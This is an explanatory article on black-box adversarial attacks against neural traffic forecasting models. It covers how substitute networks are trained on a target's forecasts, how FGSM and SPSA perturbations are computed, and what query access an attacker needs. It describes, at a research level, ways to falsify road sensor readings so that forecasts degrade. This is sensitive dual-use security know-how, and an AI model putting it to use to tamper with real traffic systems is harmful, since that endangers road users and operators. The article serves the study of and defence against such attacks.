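# Black-box attacks on traffic forecasting models using substitute networks

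## Traffic forecasting models and how they can be attacked

Traffic forecasting predicts how many vehicles will pass points on a road network, or how fast they will move, over the coming minutes or hours. Navigation services, signal control and congestion management use these forecasts. The most accurate models are neural networks that take recent road sensor readings as input. A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can cause a large error in the output.

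In a black-box attack with a substitute network, the attacker cannot inspect the forecasting model (the target model) but can send it inputs and record its forecasts. The attacker uses these records to train a second network, the substitute, to imitate the target. The attacker then uses the substitute to work out which false traffic readings would do the most harm, and feeds those readings to the target. Poudel and Li (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models*, ran this attack on forecasting models for Los Angeles and raised one model's error by up to 54%.

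### Sensors, graphs and the forecasting task

A traffic state is the condition of a road at one place and time. Forecasters usually express it as speed or as flow (also called volume), the number of vehicles that pass a sensor in a fixed interval. California's transportation department, Caltrans, collects such data through its Performance Measurement System (PeMS). According to Caltrans' *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, nearly 40,000 detectors on freeways in the state's major metropolitan areas report in real time, and the archive covers more than ten years. Registration is free and approval typically takes a day or two, so an attacker could get the same data that researchers have used to build many of the field's benchmarks.

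The 2021 experiment used hourly data from 150 PeMS sensors in Los Angeles, mostly along highways, from January 2018 to the end of June 2019. Traffic volumes vary widely between these sensors, according to *Network-wide Multi-step Traffic Volume Prediction using Graph Convolutional Gated Recurrent Neural Network* (Lin, Li and Zhu, 2021). One sensor covers a single lane of a local road and peaks at about 1,000 vehicles an hour, while another covers six highway lanes and records more than 10,000 in the morning.

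A forecasting model also needs to represent how traffic at one sensor relates to traffic at others, and most models of the past decade do this with a graph. Each sensor is a node, and each edge has a weight for how closely its two sensors are linked. The adjacency matrix holds all these weights, so it has 22,500 entries for 150 sensors. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to the weights, because two sensors on opposite sides of a highway may be close together but record quite different traffic. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the driving distance d from one sensor to the other and sets the weight to exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the distances. The weight is 1 at distance zero, about 0.37 when d equals σ and about 0.02 when d is twice σ, and it is set to zero beyond a threshold distance.

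"Network-wide" means that the model forecasts every sensor at once, whereas older methods often handled a single road link. "Multi-step" means that it forecasts several future time steps. In the Los Angeles setting, the model takes in the past 12 hours of readings from 150 sensors, called the input window, and forecasts the next 12 hours, so it has 1,800 input values and 1,800 output values. Each example needs 24 consecutive hours, so sliding the window forward one hour at a time over the 13,104 hours of data gives 13,081 examples. Lin and colleagues used 9,157 of them for training, 1,308 for validation and 2,616 for testing. Many other studies use five-minute readings, so their 12 steps cover only one hour.

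### Measuring the error

Suppose a model forecasts 1,100 vehicles at one sensor and 2,500 at another, and the true counts are 1,000 and 2,000. The errors are 100 and 500, and their average, the mean absolute error (MAE), is 300. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, √((100² + 500²) / 2) ≈ 361. If both errors were 300, MAE and RMSE would both be 300. RMSE therefore penalizes occasional large errors more heavily than MAE does, and in flow data large errors tend to come from the busiest roads.

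On the Los Angeles test set, the network-wide MAE is an average over 2,616 windows, 12 hours and 150 sensors, or about 4.7 million forecasts. This average can hide large errors at a few sensors. If an attacker raised the MAE at five sensors by 300 vehicles an hour and left the others unchanged, the network-wide MAE would rise by only 10 vehicles an hour.

Before training, researchers usually apply z-score normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the data from each reading and divides the result by the standard deviation. For example, if the mean were 4,000 vehicles an hour and the standard deviation 2,000, a reading of 5,000 would become 0.5 and a reading of 3,000 would become −0.5. Attack papers often state the budget, the largest permitted change to a reading, in these units. If all sensors share one mean and one standard deviation, a budget of 0.2 in this example would allow a change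 of up to 400 vehicles an hour at every sensor. That is 4% of the flow on a highway carrying 10,000 vehicles an hour, but 40% of the peak flow on a lane that carries at most 1,000.

### Four forecasters

DCRNN, the diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network of Li and colleagues, models traffic as spreading along the road graph by a random walk, in which a walker moves from one sensor to another with a probability proportional to the weight of the edge between them. The model mixes the sensors' readings in proportion to the walker's chances of being at each sensor after one step, two steps and so on. It does this in both directions, to capture influence from upstream and downstream, and training sets how much each number of steps counts. The mixtures go into a recurrent network, which processes them in order of time and carries a running summary forward. One such network, the encoder,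 processes the past 12 time steps. A second, the decoder, starts from the encoder's final summary and produces the forecasts one by one, using each as input for the next. On speed data from Los Angeles, DCRNN had an MAE of 3.60 miles an hour when forecasting one hour ahead, against 4.37 for a recurrent network without a graph.

Lin and colleagues objected to the fixed graph. An on-ramp between two neighbouring sensors can make their counts diverge, and traffic on a main road that drivers use as an alternative to a highway can rise and fall with the highway's even though the two are not neighbours on the map. Their model, GCGRNN (graph convolutional gated recurrent neural network), keeps the encoder and decoder but takes no distances as input. Instead, the entries of the adjacency matrix are parameters that training adjusts to reduce the forecast error. GCGRNN was more accurate than DCRNN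 on the 150 sensors, with an MAE of 343 vehicles an hour against 460 and an RMSE of 541 against 764. The change also matters to an outsider, who could approximate DCRNN's graph from a road map but would find GCGRNN's only inside the trained model.

Linear regression is far simpler and uses a separate model for each sensor. It forecasts traffic for a future hour as a weighted sum of the sensor's past 12 readings, with weights that minimise the squared error on past data. Falsifying one reading by 100 vehicles changes a forecast for that sensor by 100 times the reading's weight and doesn't affect forecasts for other sensors. Accuracy varies with the implementation. Lin and colleagues' version had an RMSE of 1,087 on the hourly Los Angeles data, while Poudel and Li's had 1,870 on the same sensors before any attack.

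The historical average needs no training. It forecasts traffic at 8:00 next Monday as the mean of the readings at 8:00 on, say, the last four Mondays. Li and colleagues found that its MAE on the Los Angeles speed data was the same, 4.16 miles an hour, for forecasts 15 minutes and an hour ahead, because the method does not use current readings. For the same reason, an attacker cannot change its forecast by falsifying the current input window. However, a false reading that stays in the records enters next week's average, with a weight of one quarter if the average covers four weeks.

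By 2026, these models are no longer the most accurate. A transformer, a type of network that weighs readings from different times and places against one another, has the lowest error on three of the four PeMS datasets in *Do We Really Need Adaptive Global Spatial Attention for Traffic Forecasting?* (2026). *LTV-CTDNet* (2026) also benchmarks general time-series models that forecast traffic without further training. Security researchers still use the older designs, and *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) includes DCRNN among its five graph-based targets.

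### Adversarial examples and the attacker's position

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The alteration is called a perturbation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute such inputs from a model's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each part of the input. In the best-known physical demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them.

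Attacking a traffic forecast differs from attacking a sign classifier in two ways. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a forecast is a number that can be wrong by any amount, so an attack's success is a matter of degree and depends on the measure of error. The attacker also lacks the correct answer, because the traffic being forecast has not happened yet, whereas anyone can see that a picture shows a stop sign. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) replaces the unknown true values with a model's own forecast plus a little random noise.

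Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a model that is already trained and in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, which makes the model faulty. The substitute-network attack is an evasion attack. Poisoning of traffic forecasters is a separate line of research, which includes a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that Zhang cites. The two kinds of attack may overlap in practice because operators often update forecasters continually, in some cases every hour, as Liu and colleagues point out. A false reading that misleads a forecast in the morning could be part of the training data by the afternoon.

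Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and the case is studied mainly to find out how much harm an attack could do at worst. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data with the same distribution as the training data.

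The traffic papers use these labels differently. Liu and colleagues' grey-box attacker has the model and the current readings but not the true future traffic. They regard this as the practical case because nobody has the future traffic at run time, though it assumes a lot of access for an outsider. Their black-box attacker may train a substitute on the target's own training data. Poudel and Li rule that out by assuming no knowledge of architecture, parameters or training data. Yet they trained their substitutes on 9,157 windows, the same number as in GCGRNN's training set, drawn from the same 150 sensors and 18 months as Lin and colleagues' data. By the taxonomy's definitions that is close to grey-box, and the result describes an attacker with unusually well-matched data.

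### The attack in five steps

1. The attacker collects input windows of real traffic readings, for instance from PeMS.
2. The attacker submits each window to the target model and stores the forecast that comes back.
3. The attacker trains a substitute network on the stored pairs of windows and forecasts, until it gives much the same forecasts as the target.
4. For a new window, the attacker computes from the substitute's gradients whether raising or lowering each of the 1,800 readings would increase the forecast error, and shifts the readings in the harmful direction, within the budget.
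5. The attacker feeds the altered window to the target model, whose forecast should now be worse.

Poudel and Li used their 9,157 windows for the second and third steps and a further 2,616 to produce and test the false readings. The fourth step is an ordinary white-box attack, since the attacker built the substitute and can inspect all of it. The attacker cannot tell from the substitute alone whether a change that harms it will also harm the target, a property known as transfer. Close imitation makes transfer more likely but does not guarantee it. Against the historical average, the attack fails completely because the forecast does not use the readings that the attacker alters.

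## What query access means

Poudel and Li assume that the attacker can feed any input to the target model and read its output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *query access* in nearly the same way, as the capability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain predictions.

For the Los Angeles models, a query is one window of 1,800 readings, and the answer is a forecast of the same size. The full attack requires the ability to submit inputs, read outputs and also change the live input. A real attacker may have one of these abilities without the others.

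### Submitting inputs

An attacker who can submit any input might send last Tuesday's traffic, an invented rush hour at 3:00 in the morning, or a real traffic window with one reading raised by 50 vehicles. Poudel and Li built their substitutes with 9,157 queries, all of them real traffic windows from PeMS, and submitted altered windows only in the attack itself.

Attacks without a substitute depend much more on this freedom. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six general time-series models. One of their methods, zeroth-order optimisation, changes a single reading slightly, queries the model again and measures how far the forecast moves. Repeating this for every reading gives an estimate of the gradient. For a window of 1,800 readings, one gradient takes 1,801 queries, one for the unaltered window and one for each reading.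 Computing a single gradient for each of the 2,616 windows that Poudel and Li attacked would take about 4.7 million queries. Their substitute needed 9,157, after which they could compute gradients without further queries.

*Adversarial diffusion attacks on graph-based traffic prediction models* attacks a black-box traffic forecaster using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which needs fewer queries. This method shifts all the readings at once in random directions and infers the gradient from the change in the output. Each estimate takes only two queries but is noisy, so an attacker usually averages many. Both methods require inputs that differ slightly from real traffic. An interface that accepted only recorded windows would stop them, but it would still have answered all 9,157 queries that Poudel and Li used for training.

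### Reading outputs

Poudel and Li's attacker receives the full numerical forecast. Over 9,157 queries, that comes to about 16.5 million numbers for the substitute to imitate. Many interfaces return less. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (NIST, 2025) separate attacks that use a classifier's confidence scores from attacks that use only the final label, and treat the label-only setting as more restrictive. In traffic, the nearest equivalent to label-only access is a map that colours each road green, orange or red. Forecasts of 6,430 and 6,480 vehicles an hour would probably get the same colour, so an attacker who changed one reading slightly would usually see no change in the map.

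### Changing the live input

A query affects only the person who sends it. If an attacker submits a false window at noon, the attacker receives the resulting forecast, and the operator's own forecast for the afternoon stays the same. To cause harm, the attacker has to alter the readings that the operator's model receives, for instance at the sensors, on the communication line or in the database. Query access does not allow this, and the taxonomy lists it as a separate capability, testing data control, which is the ability to perturb the inputs of a deployed model.

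The 2021 experiment does not show this gap, because Poudel and Li fed the 2,616 altered windows to the target the same way they had fed it the 9,157 queries. The live input of a working system is harder to alter. The window moves forward one step at a time, so each reading stays in it for 12 steps and affects 12 successive forecasts. Poudel and Li computed each altered window separately, so their method could raise the 8:00 reading at one sensor in one window and lower the same reading in the next. An attacker could reproduce that by rewriting the operator's database every hour, but not by tampering with a sensor.

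The attacker also has to prepare the false readings before the real ones arrive. Liu and colleagues use a forecasting model to estimate the latest readings from earlier ones, then compute the perturbation from that estimate.

### Neighbouring kinds of access

Query access requires the ability to choose the model's inputs, so someone who only records public sensor readings and an operator's published forecasts does not have it. They collect pairs of inputs and outputs, but cannot find out how the model reacts to a window of readings that never occurred. This limitation matters little for the 2021 method, because its training queries were all real traffic.

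An attacker can also train a substitute without querying the target, using windows from a public archive and the traffic that actually followed them. This substitute learns about traffic but not about the target's particular mistakes. NIST, describing attacks in general, reports that some researchers train the substitute on the target's answers and others train several models without querying the target. Liu and colleagues' black-box attacker may do either. Poudel and Li trained substitutes only on the target's answers, so their results cannot show how much the queries added.

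Liu and colleagues' grey-box attacker has the target model, so it needs neither queries nor a substitute. It lacks only the true future traffic and would count as almost white-box by NIST's definitions.

| Attacker | Chooses inputs | Reads the target's forecasts | Changes the live input | Sees inside the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Poudel and Li | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
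| Passive recorder | No | Only what the operator publishes | No | No |
| Substitute without queries | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, grey-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The passive recorder and the attacker without queries would still need to change the live input before they could do any damage.

### The attack in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies the two halves of the attack differently. Training a substitute on the target's outputs resembles model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to learn about a model. The taxonomy lists model extraction as a privacy compromise. Feeding the target an altered window is evasion, which it lists as an integrity violation. A separate passage on transferability covers their combination.

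On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of a new edition. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks and take actions with some independence. The draft still classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Query access is a capability, whereas "black-box" and "grey-box" describe knowledge, so an attacker can have full query access and also know a good deal about the training data.

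### Three hard cases

A navigation app does not give its users query access to the forecasting model. Users can choose a route and a departure time, but the app selects the traffic data, and the output they see is often a travel time or a colour. They may still be able to change the live input to some extent. Liu and colleagues note that forecasting systems draw on thousands of GPS devices in vehicles. A driver whose device reports false positions would alter that data without sending a query.

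A driver who did this and then watched the map would be querying the public system once per time step. This would be a poor way to estimate gradients, because 1,801 queries at five-minute steps take more than six days, and the other readings would have to stay fixed throughout.

Outsiders cannot submit windows to a control centre's private model or see its forecasts, so at most they could train a substitute on public readings without queries. An employee or contractor with a login may have full query access to the same model. Query access therefore depends on the person as well as the model. Where the model runs also matters, and organisations may run models for similar work on their own premises or in a third party's cloud. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers both in its example of predictive maintenance.

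A vendor's forecasting interface is the clearest case of query access. A customer sends any recent readings they choose and receives a numerical forecast. Zhang and colleagues define the black-box setting as one in which an attacker can obtain predictions only through such an interface. But one customer cannot alter another customer's readings, so this access does not let an attacker change the live input.

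In the vendor case, a traffic agency using Zhang and colleagues' set-up would send each sensor's readings separately, because the set-up forecasts one series at a time. A false reading at one sensor would therefore not affect forecasts for the others. Estimating a gradient would take only 13 queries for a window of 12 readings. The vendor might also run a version tuned for the agency, in which case an attacker with an ordinary account would be querying a related model, not the target.

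### How long passive collection takes

A model in use receives one new input window per time step, so an attacker who only records its inputs and outputs gains one input-output pair per step. Collecting the 9,157 pairs that Poudel and Li used would take about 381 days at hourly steps, 95 days at 15-minute steps and 32 days at five-minute steps. An attacker with query access could collect them in about two and a half hours at one query per second.

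This assumes that the operator publishes complete forecasts for every sensor. The attacker could recover past input windows from an archive such as PeMS, but would have to record the forecasts as they appeared unless the operator archived those too.

Collecting examples every five minutes would take only 32 days, but it would give the substitute far less varied training data than collecting the same number hourly. Hourly collection covers slightly more than a year, including every season and nearly all the public holidays. Five-minute collection covers four or five of each day of the week in a single season, and neighbouring windows are almost identical because traffic changes little in five minutes.

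Slow collection has a different weakness because the target model may change before it ends. If the operator retrained the model every month, 381 days of input-output pairs would come from about 13 versions, and the substitute would learn a mix of them.

### How black-box was the 2021 experiment?

Poudel and Li's attacker had data closely matched to the target's, which already brings the setting close to grey-box, and also knew the layout of the target's input. A network-wide model accepts only windows from its own sensors in a fixed order, so the attacker had to know which 150 sensors the model used and how to arrange them. NIST calls this knowing the feature representation and lists it as another common grey-box assumption. Here this information was easy to find, because the GitHub page for GCGRNN offers the hourly dataset for all 150 sensors as a single file.

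The queries and the attacked windows also came from the same 18 months, and they may share hours of traffic. The data cover 546 days, enough for only 546 separate 24-hour windows, but Poudel and Li had 13,081 because the windows overlap. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 hours, so how much traffic the queries share with the attacked windows depends heavily on how the researchers divided the data.

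If the split was chronological, with the earliest 70% of examples used for queries, the next 10% unused and the last 20% attacked, the queries would cover January 2018 to mid-January 2019. The attacked windows would run from mid-March to the end of June 2019. A gap of about 53 days would separate the two sets, so they would share no hours. Even without the gap, only 23 of the 2,616 attacked windows would share any hours with the queries.

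Under a random split, by contrast, about 91% of attacked windows would have at least one of their two immediate neighbours among the queries, and practically all would share hours with some query. The substitute would then have trained on the target's answers to nearly the same inputs, so it would probably imitate the target better on those windows than on new traffic. The measured damage would therefore overstate what an attacker with only older data could achieve.

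Poudel and Li write that they "sampled" the 9,157 inputs from the 13,081 but do not say how. Lin and colleagues used the same proportions for GCGRNN's training and test sets and also do not say whether their split was chronological. Liu and colleagues state that they kept their data in chronological order and tested on the last 20%.

Before the attack, GCGRNN had an RMSE of 530 and DCRNN 770 on the attacked windows, against 541 and 764 on Lin and colleagues' test set. The errors would probably have been clearly lower if many of the attacked windows had come from the targets' own training data. Poudel and Li therefore most likely attacked windows that the targets had not trained on, perhaps the same test set. This does not settle the main question, because a random test set would also overlap in time with the training set.

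In a cleaner experiment, an attacker could query the target with public PeMS windows from before 2018, for whichever of the 150 sensors existed then, and attack it on traffic from 2019. Attacking an operator with private sensors would be harder, since an outsider would have no real windows to send.

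## Training a substitute network on the target's answers

The method that Poudel and Li applied to traffic comes from research on image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained automatically and hosted on their own servers. They could submit any image and used only the label returned, such as "3" for a handwritten digit. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which they discarded to keep the test strict.

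Papernot and colleagues could not compute the gradients of these models without the parameters, so they trained a substitute. In principle an attacker could submit every possible input and get a perfect copy, but even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 image could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 images. They also tried Gaussian noise as training inputs, but the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target was built for.

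### The training loop for classifiers

Their solution was to start from a few realistic inputs and let the substitute itself guide the choice of new ones:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. The attacker queries the target for the label of every image in the set.
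4. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on the labelled images.
5. The attacker adds an altered copy of every image to the set and returns to step 3.

Step 5 is Jacobian-based data augmentation. If S_ρ is the set of images in round ρ, the next set is

S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

Here F is the substitute and Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to image x. The Jacobian J_F(x) is a table of the derivatives of each substitute output with respect to each pixel, and the formula uses only the row for the target's label. The function sgn turns each derivative into +1 or −1, so each pixel is brightened or darkened by λ, whichever raises the substitute's score for that label. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The altered copies lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, and training on the target's labels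 for them corrects the substitute there.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 starting images, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues ran the first σ rounds normally and then altered only κ randomly chosen images per round, a technique called reservoir sampling. The total becomes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

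Repeated steps in one direction also pushed pixels outside the valid range. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds fixed much of this. After nine rounds, the substitute gave the same label as a neural-network target on 89% of test images, compared with 78% without the reversal.

An attack could succeed with an inaccurate substitute. In one test on MetaMind's classifier, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting substitute labelled only 67% of standard test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's model misclassified 79% of the images they altered using the substitute.

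### Copying a forecaster

A traffic forecast is a list of numbers, so the substitute has to produce numbers close to the target's. If f is the target, g the substitute and x_i the windows that the attacker submitted, training looks for the parameters of g that minimise

Σ_i ‖g(x_i) − f(x_i)‖²

A substitute network is trained to match the target's forecasts, whereas an ordinary forecaster g is trained to match the real traffic by minimising Σ_i ‖g(x_i) − y_i‖², where y_i is the traffic that followed window x_i. Suppose the target forecast 4,600 vehicles for an hour in which 5,000 passed. The substitute should also output 4,600, despite the error of 400 vehicles, because outputting the true count would make it a worse copy of the target.

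An attacker can also query the target with an invented rush hour and train the substitute on the target's forecast. Records of real traffic could not supply a label y_i for such an input. Zhang instead has the attacker train on public traffic data, which limits training to conditions that sensors have recorded.

Papernot and colleagues' augmentation doesn't carry over directly to forecasting. In a classifier, the target's label determines which row of the Jacobian to use. A forecaster for 150 sensors and 12 hours has 1,800 outputs and no label, so the attacker would have to choose one quantity to follow, such as the sum of all forecasts or the forecast for one road. Six rounds from 100 starting windows would take a manageable 6,400 queries.

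### The 2021 substitute

Poudel and Li trained the substitute on the 9,157 recorded windows and the target's forecasts for them, without augmentation. They normalised both with the mean and standard deviation of the windows.

Poudel and Li's substitute was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network designed for image recognition. Each block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. They chose it because residual networks like this one had done very well at classifying time series. They resized its input and output to fit 150 sensors by 12 time steps and removed the early layers' pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with a single one. Pooling loses little in an image with hundreds of pixels on each side, but pooling a 12-hour window in pairs would leave only six steps.

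They used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.005. They trained each substitute to minimise the RMSE over 50 passes through the data in batches of 24 windows, or about 19,100 updates. There was one substitute for each of the four targets, and the four differed only in their random starting parameters and the answers they learned from, since they shared the same architecture and settings. With only one substitute per target, the results do not show how much another random start would have changed them.

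ResNet-50 contains no road graph, unlike DCRNN and GCGRNN, but results from Papernot and colleagues suggest this may matter little. Across nine substitute architectures for digit recognition, they found that the number, type and size of layers had a limited effect on the attack, although removing all the convolutional layers weakened it noticeably.

More seriously, Poudel and Li give no figure for how well any substitute copied its target, writing only that they trained and tuned each one until it performed similarly. The natural measure would have been the RMSE between the two models' forecasts on the 2,616 windows they kept for the attack. Since GCGRNN's error against true traffic was 530 vehicles an hour, a difference of 50 would indicate a close copy, while a difference of 500 would mean that the substitute had learned roughly how traffic behaves but little about GCGRNN in particular.

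Poudel and Li infer the quality of the copy from the attack's effect. DCRNN's forecasts moved furthest, which they take as a sign that the substitute closely resembled DCRNN. But DCRNN may react more strongly than the other models to any change in its input, in which case attacks built on even a poor copy would do a lot of damage. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) separates these two explanations for classifiers, finding that the damage depends on both how well the two models' gradients align and how large the target's gradients are.

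### Why matching forecasts does not fix the gradients

A substitute can match the target's forecasts on every queried window and still differ from the target on others. For example, the target might forecast traffic from two neighbouring sensors, a and b, as f = 3a − b, while the substitute has learned g = a + b. The models agree whenever the two sensors have equal readings. If both sensors read 1,000, both models forecast 2,000. An attacker who queried only windows with equal readings would find no error in the substitute.

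The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), one of two methods that Poudel and Li used to compute false readings, shifts every reading by the budget ε, up or down according to the sign of the substitute's gradient for that reading. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecast.

| Change to the readings | Effect on g | Effect on f |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a and b by ε (FGSM on g) | +2ε | +2ε |
| Raise a by ε, lower b by ε (best against f) | 0 | +4ε |

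With a budget of 100 vehicles, the attack computed on g raises the real forecast from 2,000 to 2,200, but a better perturbation would raise it to 2,400. The attacker cannot find that perturbation using g because it does not change g's output.

Training could also have produced a different substitute. Every function of the form (1 + k)a + (1 − k)b gives 2a when a equals b, for any k. The target has k = 2 and the substitute above has k = 0. Training on equal readings doesn't determine k, so its value depends on factors such as the random starting parameters. With k above 1, FGSM on the substitute would find the best perturbation. With k = −2, the substitute would be −a + 3b, and FGSM would lower a and raise b. That would lower the real forecast by 4ε when the attacker meant to raise it, and might bring it closer to the true value.

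Training on recorded data determines the gradient only along directions in which the data vary. In the example, the data vary only along the line where a and b rise together. The gradients of f and g, (3, −1) and (1, 1), have the same component along this line and differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. A similar idea appears in research on explaining models' decisions, where many methods rely on gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that such explanations are easy to manipulate, and makes them more robust by keeping only the part that lies along directions in which the real data vary.

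Real sensors never agree exactly, but the problem remains when two of them nearly agree. Suppose the average of a and b varies with a standard deviation of 2,000 vehicles an hour, and the gap a − b varies independently with a standard deviation of 50. The target f equals twice the average plus twice the gap, while the substitute g equals twice the average. They differ by about 100 vehicles an hour, and g reproduces 99.94% of the variance in f. Learning how f reacts to the gap would therefore reduce the training error very little. An attack that raises a by 100 and lowers b by 100 changes the gap by 200, four times its standard deviation, so it relies on the reaction that the substitute has barely learned. Close agreement between the forecasts would not reveal this weakness.

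### Traffic sensors move together

A few patterns account for much of the variation in traffic data. *Traffic Predictive Control from Low-Rank Structure* (2016) applies principal component analysis to 132 days of measured flows. The method finds a few patterns that, combined in varying amounts, reproduce the data as closely as possible. Three to five patterns captured much of the day-to-day variation. *A Joint Information-Theoretic and Graph Learning Framework for Sensor Placement* (2026) gives further evidence. With sensors on fewer than 3% of a network's links, a reconstruction based on principal components generally had lower errors in flow and density than the paper's own graph-based method, apparently because a few patterns dominate the traffic on all the links.

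The correlation is not equally strong everywhere. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) examines minute-by-minute flows at 35 detectors on the Cologne orbital motorway, and in one of its correlation patterns only detectors close to each other remain correlated. But minute counts are noisy, and the hourly totals that Poudel and Li used average out much of that noise, so their sensors were probably more strongly correlated.

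A window of 1,800 readings from Los Angeles therefore varies mainly in a few ways, such as a heavier or lighter morning peak across the whole city. The 9,157 recorded windows mainly tested how the targets respond to those variations. FGSM raises or lowers each of the 1,800 readings separately, and nearly all the possible combinations look unlike any traffic the sensors have recorded. So a traffic substitute normally matches the target's forecasts better than its gradients, and training on recorded traffic alone cannot fix this.

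Queries that depart from recorded traffic could expose the error. For example, if the attacker submits a = 1,100 and b = 900, the target returns 2,400 and the substitute returns 2,000. Papernot and colleagues' augmentation would not expose the error in this example because it takes its step from the substitute's gradient, which raises both readings to 1,100, where the two models again agree. Shifting each reading up or down at random would expose the error half the time. Poudel and Li's assumptions allowed such queries.

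Copying the target in several rounds may also help. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) trains a series of substitutes on a classifier's scores, each copying the classifier more closely than the last, and proves that the procedure finds a perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. This guarantee does not cover the size of a forecasting error, because a forecasting model does not choose between classes.

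A researcher who has both models can measure the problem directly by comparing their gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In its tests on handwritten digits, a higher cosine went with more similar perturbations. For f and g the cosine is about 0.45, although their forecasts on the recorded data are identical. Papernot and colleagues compared only the signs of the gradients, which are all that FGSM uses. On the pixels that mattered for recognising a digit, the signs for their substitute and target agreed more often than the roughly half expected by chance, and the agreement grew as training went on.

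Poudel and Li ran the targets on their own computer, so they could have made either comparison for the neural networks. An outsider would have to estimate the target's gradient through queries. Changing one reading at a time takes 1,801 queries per window, but a handful of windows would be enough for a check.

### Why the historical average cannot be copied

The problem with the historical average is more basic, because its forecast depends on the hour, the weekday and earlier weeks' readings, not on the input window. Poudel and Li point out that their substitute receives 12 hours of flow without the hour or day of the readings.

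Suppose traffic on a holiday Monday looks just like traffic on a Sunday. The historical average might forecast 9,000 vehicles for the Monday, based on four working Mondays, and 5,000 for the Sunday. The substitute receives the same input window for both days, so it must give the same forecast for both. The forecast that minimizes squared error is 7,000, which is off by 2,000 on each day.

Most windows give some hint of the time, since a morning peak differs from an evening one, so a substitute could learn a rough imitation. But the average also depends on readings from earlier weeks, which are not in the window and which more queries of the same kind would not supply.

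An attacker could add the time of day, the date and the past weeks' readings to the substitute's input. The substitute might then copy the target perfectly, but a perfect copy's output would not depend on the current readings, so its gradients for them would be zero. Any gradient that Poudel and Li's substitute had for those readings was therefore a copying error. FGSM still turned it into a perturbation, because the method uses only the sign of each gradient.

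### Estimating gradients without a substitute

An attacker can avoid the problem of imperfect copies by querying the target itself for its gradient. *Adversarial diffusion attacks on graph-based traffic prediction models* does this with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Let U be the current perturbation, Φ(U) the harm that it does, and Δ a random list with +1 or −1 for each reading under attack. The estimated gradient for reading j is

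[Φ(U + cΔ) − Φ(U − cΔ)] / (2cΔ_j)

where c is the size of the trial shift. The attacker submits one window with the readings shifted by cΔ and another with them shifted the opposite way.

On average, the method recovers the true gradient of f = 3a − b, which is (3, −1) and could not be determined from recorded traffic. The estimate is (2, 2) if Δ shifts both readings the same way and (4, −4) if it shifts them in opposite ways. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimates average to (3, −1).

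At each iteration, the attack estimates the gradient, moves the perturbation a small step in that direction and clips any reading that falls outside the permitted range. The harm Φ compares the altered forecast with the model's own forecast for the unaltered window. The experiments used speed data from Los Angeles and Hong Kong, and the attack aimed to lower the forecast speeds to create false congestion. It could alter only a limited set of sensors, but could set their readings anywhere from zero to one and a half times the true value. To choose these sensors, the attack first ran 100 iterations on the whole network and scored each sensor by how far its forecast moved.

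The main attack then ran for 30,000 iterations at two queries each, or about 60,000 queries for one input window, compared with 9,157 for a substitute that the attacker can reuse on every later window. Attacking all of Poudel and Li's 2,616 windows this way would take about 157 million queries. New speed data arrive every five minutes, so an attacker would have to send 200 queries a second to finish one window before the next replaced it.

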